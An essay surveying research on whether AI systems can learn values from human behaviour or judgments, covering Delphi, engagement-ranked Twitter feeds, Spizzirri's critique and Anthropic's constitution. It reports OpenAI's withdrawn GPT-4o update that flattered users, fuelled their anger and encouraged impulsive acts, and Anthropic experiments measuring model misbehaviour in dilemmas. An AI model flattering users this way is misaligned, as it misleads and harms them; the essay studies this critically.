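A machine could learn what is right from what people *say* is right, rather than inferring it from what they do or want. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from educated white Americans who did the work online for pay. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a verdict. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

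On situations it hadn't seen in training, Delphi's verdicts matched people's 92.8 percent of the time. GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model of the period, matched them 79.5 percent of the time without being given examples. Jiang and colleagues preferred training on people's judgements to writing down moral rules, partly because rules tend to fail in unexpected situations. They also wanted to rely as little as possible on their own values.

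Delphi's developers relied on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to test the model for prejudice. They combined 38 rights from the Declaration with 213 descriptions of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Any answer that disagreed with a statement counted as an error. The error rate was 1.3 percent overall, but about 6 percent for statements that described people by wealth or social class, such as poor or homeless people.

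Jiang and colleagues then changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right. They also retrained the model with extra judgments on topics where it had gone wrong, many of them about race and gender, and called the new version Delphi+.

| | Errors with "have the right" | Errors with "should have the right" |
|---|---|---|
| **Delphi** | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| **Delphi+** | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The improvement from adding "should" suggests that some of the errors came from an ambiguity. "Homeless people have the right to equal pay" may mean that they are entitled to it, or that the law and their employers grant it. Someone who denies the second claim may be describing an injustice without approving of it. Jiang and colleagues see a tension here between the world as it is and an ideal world.

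On either reading of the statements, Delphi's disagreement counts as an error only because the researchers assumed, as they openly say, that everybody ought to have these rights. If most of the people who supplied the judgments had thought that the poor should not own property, that answer from Delphi would have matched their views, and the researchers would still have wanted to correct it.

Jiang and colleagues also combined Delphi with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The original Delphi sometimes went badly wrong on strange questions, such as whether it is acceptable to commit genocide if it creates jobs. The combined system did 3.7 percent better on questions of this kind and 2.0 percent worse on ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues follow the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought we should use principles to correct our judgments about cases and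 use those judgments to correct our principles. That is good advice, but it doesn't take us from facts to values, because it starts with judgments we already find credible.

### Whether Delphi only describes

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that a model that produces moral judgments is normative whatever its developers intend, because a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be. They therefore deny that a model like Delphi, whose developers had called its first version a model of "descriptive ethics", merely describes people's moral views.

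This seems too strong. Delphi's output could be worded as a prediction, such as "most of the people we asked would call this wrong", much as an anthropologist reports what a village disapproves of. But its actual output is "it's wrong", and a user who has asked whether to do something will probably take that as advice. So Talat and colleagues are right about how people are likely to use such a model. Jiang and colleagues now say that Delphi's predictions of people's judgments are not endorsements, and that it is not ready to guide everyday decisions.

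Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average opinion as correct. When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the truth. They argue that morality is different because it has no single answer that we can verify. A moral realist would say that there is an answer, but would still have no way to check the crowd's average against it. As with Condorcet's theorem, we need some other reason to believe that the crowd judges well. Talat and colleagues mention prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe and a model trained on the average opinion could learn.

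Some of the verdicts aren't moral. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both if you are pregnant and if you are a Mormon. The first coffee warning is presumably about health and the second about a religious rule. Someone who isn't a Mormon can accept the second as a report of what Mormonism requires. Giving both warnings in the same words hides this difference.

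Their last objection is that societies improve their moral views through argument, and nobody can argue with an average. If a person condemns something, we can ask her why, and she may change her mind. If developers had trained Delphi on the opinions of 1800, it would have reproduced the defences of slavery, and its accuracy would have given nobody a reason to doubt them.

### From "common" to "right"

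People's moral verdicts may also already contain inferences from "is" to "ought". Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, ran five studies with 629 children and adults. They think the habit begins with how we explain things. When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, we first think of the roses' own qualities, such as their beauty and sweet smell. The real reason has more to do with trade, since sellers needed a flower they could import in bulk in February. But if we think people give roses because roses are beautiful, we can easily conclude that people *ought* to give them.

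In the first study, 122 American adults read six short passages about common habits. In one, they read that 94 percent of Americans eat pizza, then rated from 1 to 9 whether it should be that so many do. They also rated fifteen explanations like the one about the roses, for example that toothpaste tastes of mint because of something about mint or toothpaste.

People who liked these explanations more also tended to approve more of the common habits. The correlation was 0.30, so each measure accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation hardly changed when Tworek and Cimpian allowed for education, intelligence, political views and belief that the world is just.

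A correlation like this doesn't show that the explanations cause the approval, so in two of the later studies Tworek and Cimpian changed the explanations people had in mind. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, adults in one experiment read that paper money is rectangular because of a historical accident, or that people give flowers on Valentine's Day because florists advertise. They were then less likely to think that the status quo is good. Rousseau and Nietzsche similarly hoped to loosen people's attachment to their institutions by explaining how those institutions arose.

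These were mild questions about pizza and flowers, and people may be more careful about slavery. But if people approve of a practice partly because it is common, their approval is weaker evidence that the practice is good than if they had judged it on its merits. Anyone training a model on moral verdicts couldn't fix this by collecting another million from people who reason the same way.

Language models also mix the common with the good, but in the opposite direction. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024), Sivaprasad and colleagues found that a model's answers shift away from what is statistically likely and towards some ideal. If someone asked such a model how much exercise people take, for instance, its answer would fall between how much they take and how much they should. They found the shift even for new concepts introduced only in the conversation, and found that the model's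 ideals don't always match people's. So a researcher who uses a language model to find out how people behave may get an answer that contains a value judgment those people might not share.

### What users click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have much larger records of behaviour than Delphi's. They typically choose which posts to show a user by predicting what she will click on, share or linger over. This treats engagement as revealed preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether choosing posts this way gives users what they say they want.

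In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter. For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's program had chosen, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions in each one, said whether it was political, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average difference between the program's choices and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

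| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The program's choices keep people on Twitter longer, according to the company's own experiments. Yet users wanted these tweets only very slightly more than the recent ones, and they wanted the program's political tweets less. As with the students who used TikTok while wishing everyone would leave it, we get different answers about what people prefer depending on whether we look at what they do or ask them what they want.

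Milli and colleagues then worked out what would happen if Twitter chose tweets by what users said they wanted. From the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, they picked the ten the user most wanted. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards the other side.

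So asking people doesn't settle what to show them. Someone who thinks a feed should please its reader will prefer the new selection, but someone who thinks citizens should hear from their opponents may not. Milli and colleagues also tried putting the less hostile tweet first when a user wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The compromise is attractive, but the researchers supplied the preference for less hostility.

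The researchers acknowledge limits to their study. They could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of which Twitter's program had already selected. They also measured how people felt just after reading each tweet, and a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on users' hostility to the other side.

In a newer experiment that changed the feed itself, researchers compared a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a feed of recent posts, and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users (Northwestern University, 2026). The third feed gave less prominence to people who post constantly, and was less likely to show toxic posts and more likely to show constructive ones. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before, which counters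 the argument that less toxic feeds are less enjoyable. But "toxic" and "constructive" are thick concepts, and the designers had to decide what counts as either before they could build the feed.

### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

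OpenAI trains its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from several sources, including whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update the company added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. Users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main source, which had been keeping flattery in check.

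Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. By then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

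OpenAI had collected much evidence that people liked the model, but concluded that releasing it had been a mistake. It judged the model against its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave and discourages flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

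Better data might have shown OpenAI that some users would come to regret the flattery. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings recorded how people felt about a single answer, and the same people might have complained if asked a month later. User feedback did in fact help alert the company over the weekend. But some people would go on enjoying the flattery, even after it had encouraged them to quit a good job or quarrel with a friend. To say that the model was bad for them too, we need a premise about welfare or honesty that we can't derive from their approval.

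### Would more data help?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no amount of data about behaviour is enough to derive values from. When someone helping to train a model picks answer A over answer B, the choice may reflect a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, a wish to fit in, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence the model. The record is the same in each case. Spizzirri writes that "no amount of additional behavioral data resolves this ambiguity", because what someone chose is logically distinct from what they ought to choose.

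The second half of this is right and Hume's law supports it, but the first half doesn't follow. Whether a person chose on a whim or from conviction is a question about her mind, and more data can help answer it. If she misunderstood the options, we can explain them and ask again. If it was a whim, she may choose differently next week, and if she wanted to fit in, she may choose differently in private. We have to assume she is roughly rational to learn anything from these tests, but that is an assumption about psychology. Spizzirri's example combines the gap between a choice and the reason for it, which more data can narrow, with the gap between that reason and what is right.

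It can also bear on the second once we have a bridge premise. If we accept that a chatbot ought not to encourage people to do things they will regret, then we can learn a great deal about how it ought to behave from records of what people regret. Hume's law also does not rule out arguments like Sinhababu's, which offer evidence instead of proof.

Spizzirri replies to a similar suggestion by arguing that assuming a framework only moves the gap. He means machines like Russell's, which are designed to estimate a person's utility function on the assumption that she has one. He calls this assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice", but it looks more like an ordinary hypothesis about people, and perhaps a false one. Following Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri thinks that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he is right, no single scale can represent everything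 a person values, and a machine designed to estimate one will get her values wrong. This would be a serious fault, but a different one from deriving an "ought" from an "is".

He adds that AI systems change the world in which people formed their values. People who have come to trust an assistant may agree to things they would once have refused, so their consent may no longer mean what it did when the designers told the assistant to ask for it. This is a good objection to fixing a machine's values permanently, and it resembles the problem of adaptive preferences.

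Spizzirri therefore wants machines whose values keep developing through contact with people and with the consequences of what the machines do. He admits that nobody knows whether this is possible. Even if it is, the resulting values could be bad, like those of a child who grows up among thieves. We would need a standard to tell whether a machine's values were improving or just changing, and the fact that they were developing doesn't provide one.

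### Where the premise comes from

Each of the main alternatives to copying people brings in a normative premise from somewhere else. Kim and colleagues look for theirs in logic. They imagine someone who steals a watch from a shop display because she wants it and can get away with taking it. Their test runs roughly like this:

1. If she thinks these reasons justify her in stealing, she must think they would justify anyone else who had them.
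2. So she must be able to believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone who had them stole.
3. But if everyone did, the shop would improve its security and she couldn't get away with it.
4. So the theft is unethical.

Facts about people still matter to this test. Pushing into a line of traffic may pass in a country where drivers expect it and fail in one where they don't, so a machine would have to learn the local custom. It would use the custom to predict what will happen, without treating it as a moral authority.

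The test wrongly condemns some harmless plans. A man who shops on Tuesday mornings because the shop is quiet couldn't do so if everyone who liked quiet shops came then, so by the test's reasoning his plan is unethical. Kim and colleagues could refine the test, but we would judge the refinements partly by whether they gave the right answer about the man, which we already know without the test. Enoch's question to Korsgaard also applies to step 2. Even if the thief is being inconsistent, it isn't obvious why that should matter to her, or why inconsistency would be what makes stealing wrong.

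Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. This helps explain why giving people what they want can sometimes fail them. A student may want her tutor to write her essay, but a tutor who does so is doing the job badly.

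MacIntyre also tried to derive standards from roles, but "slave" was a role too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer this objection, as he could not, because slaves did not negotiate the standards for being a good slave. Their answer relies on the normative premise that standards bind when the people affected agree to them. Rousseau saw that how people came to agree matters, since a desperate person may accept almost anything. Gabriel likewise thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, and he requires the principles to be fair. If people disagree about what is fair, we can't work out who is right from a record of what they have agreed to so far.

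AI companies can also write the principles down themselves. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to follow a constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. An early version borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The source of the normative premises is clear, because Anthropic chose them. Other people can read them and object, although they can't make the company act on their objections. This partly answers Talat and colleagues' complaint that nobody can argue with an average.

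Spizzirri argues that telling a model to be both helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. This is true of a short list of principles, though a longer document can include rules for particular conflicts, as a legal code does. He also argues that training teaches a model which answers count as following the constitution without teaching it what the constitution means. He calls the distance between matching a pattern and grasping a principle "the entire is-ought gap". But a pupil who memorizes the answers without understanding the lesson has learned it badly, rather than derived an "ought" from an "is", and a teacher can find this out by giving him a new problem.

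Researchers at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026). They trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits, as we would expect if it had only matched a pattern. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although those situations were very different from the ones in the test. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

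So a model can apply some of what it learns to situations unlike those in its training, which counts against Spizzirri's claim that it learns only the surface of its principles. The experiments measure how well a model does what Anthropic thinks it should, and "misbehaviour" means falling short of that. If a company's constitution required its model to agree with whatever users said, similar training could presumably make the model do so more consistently.
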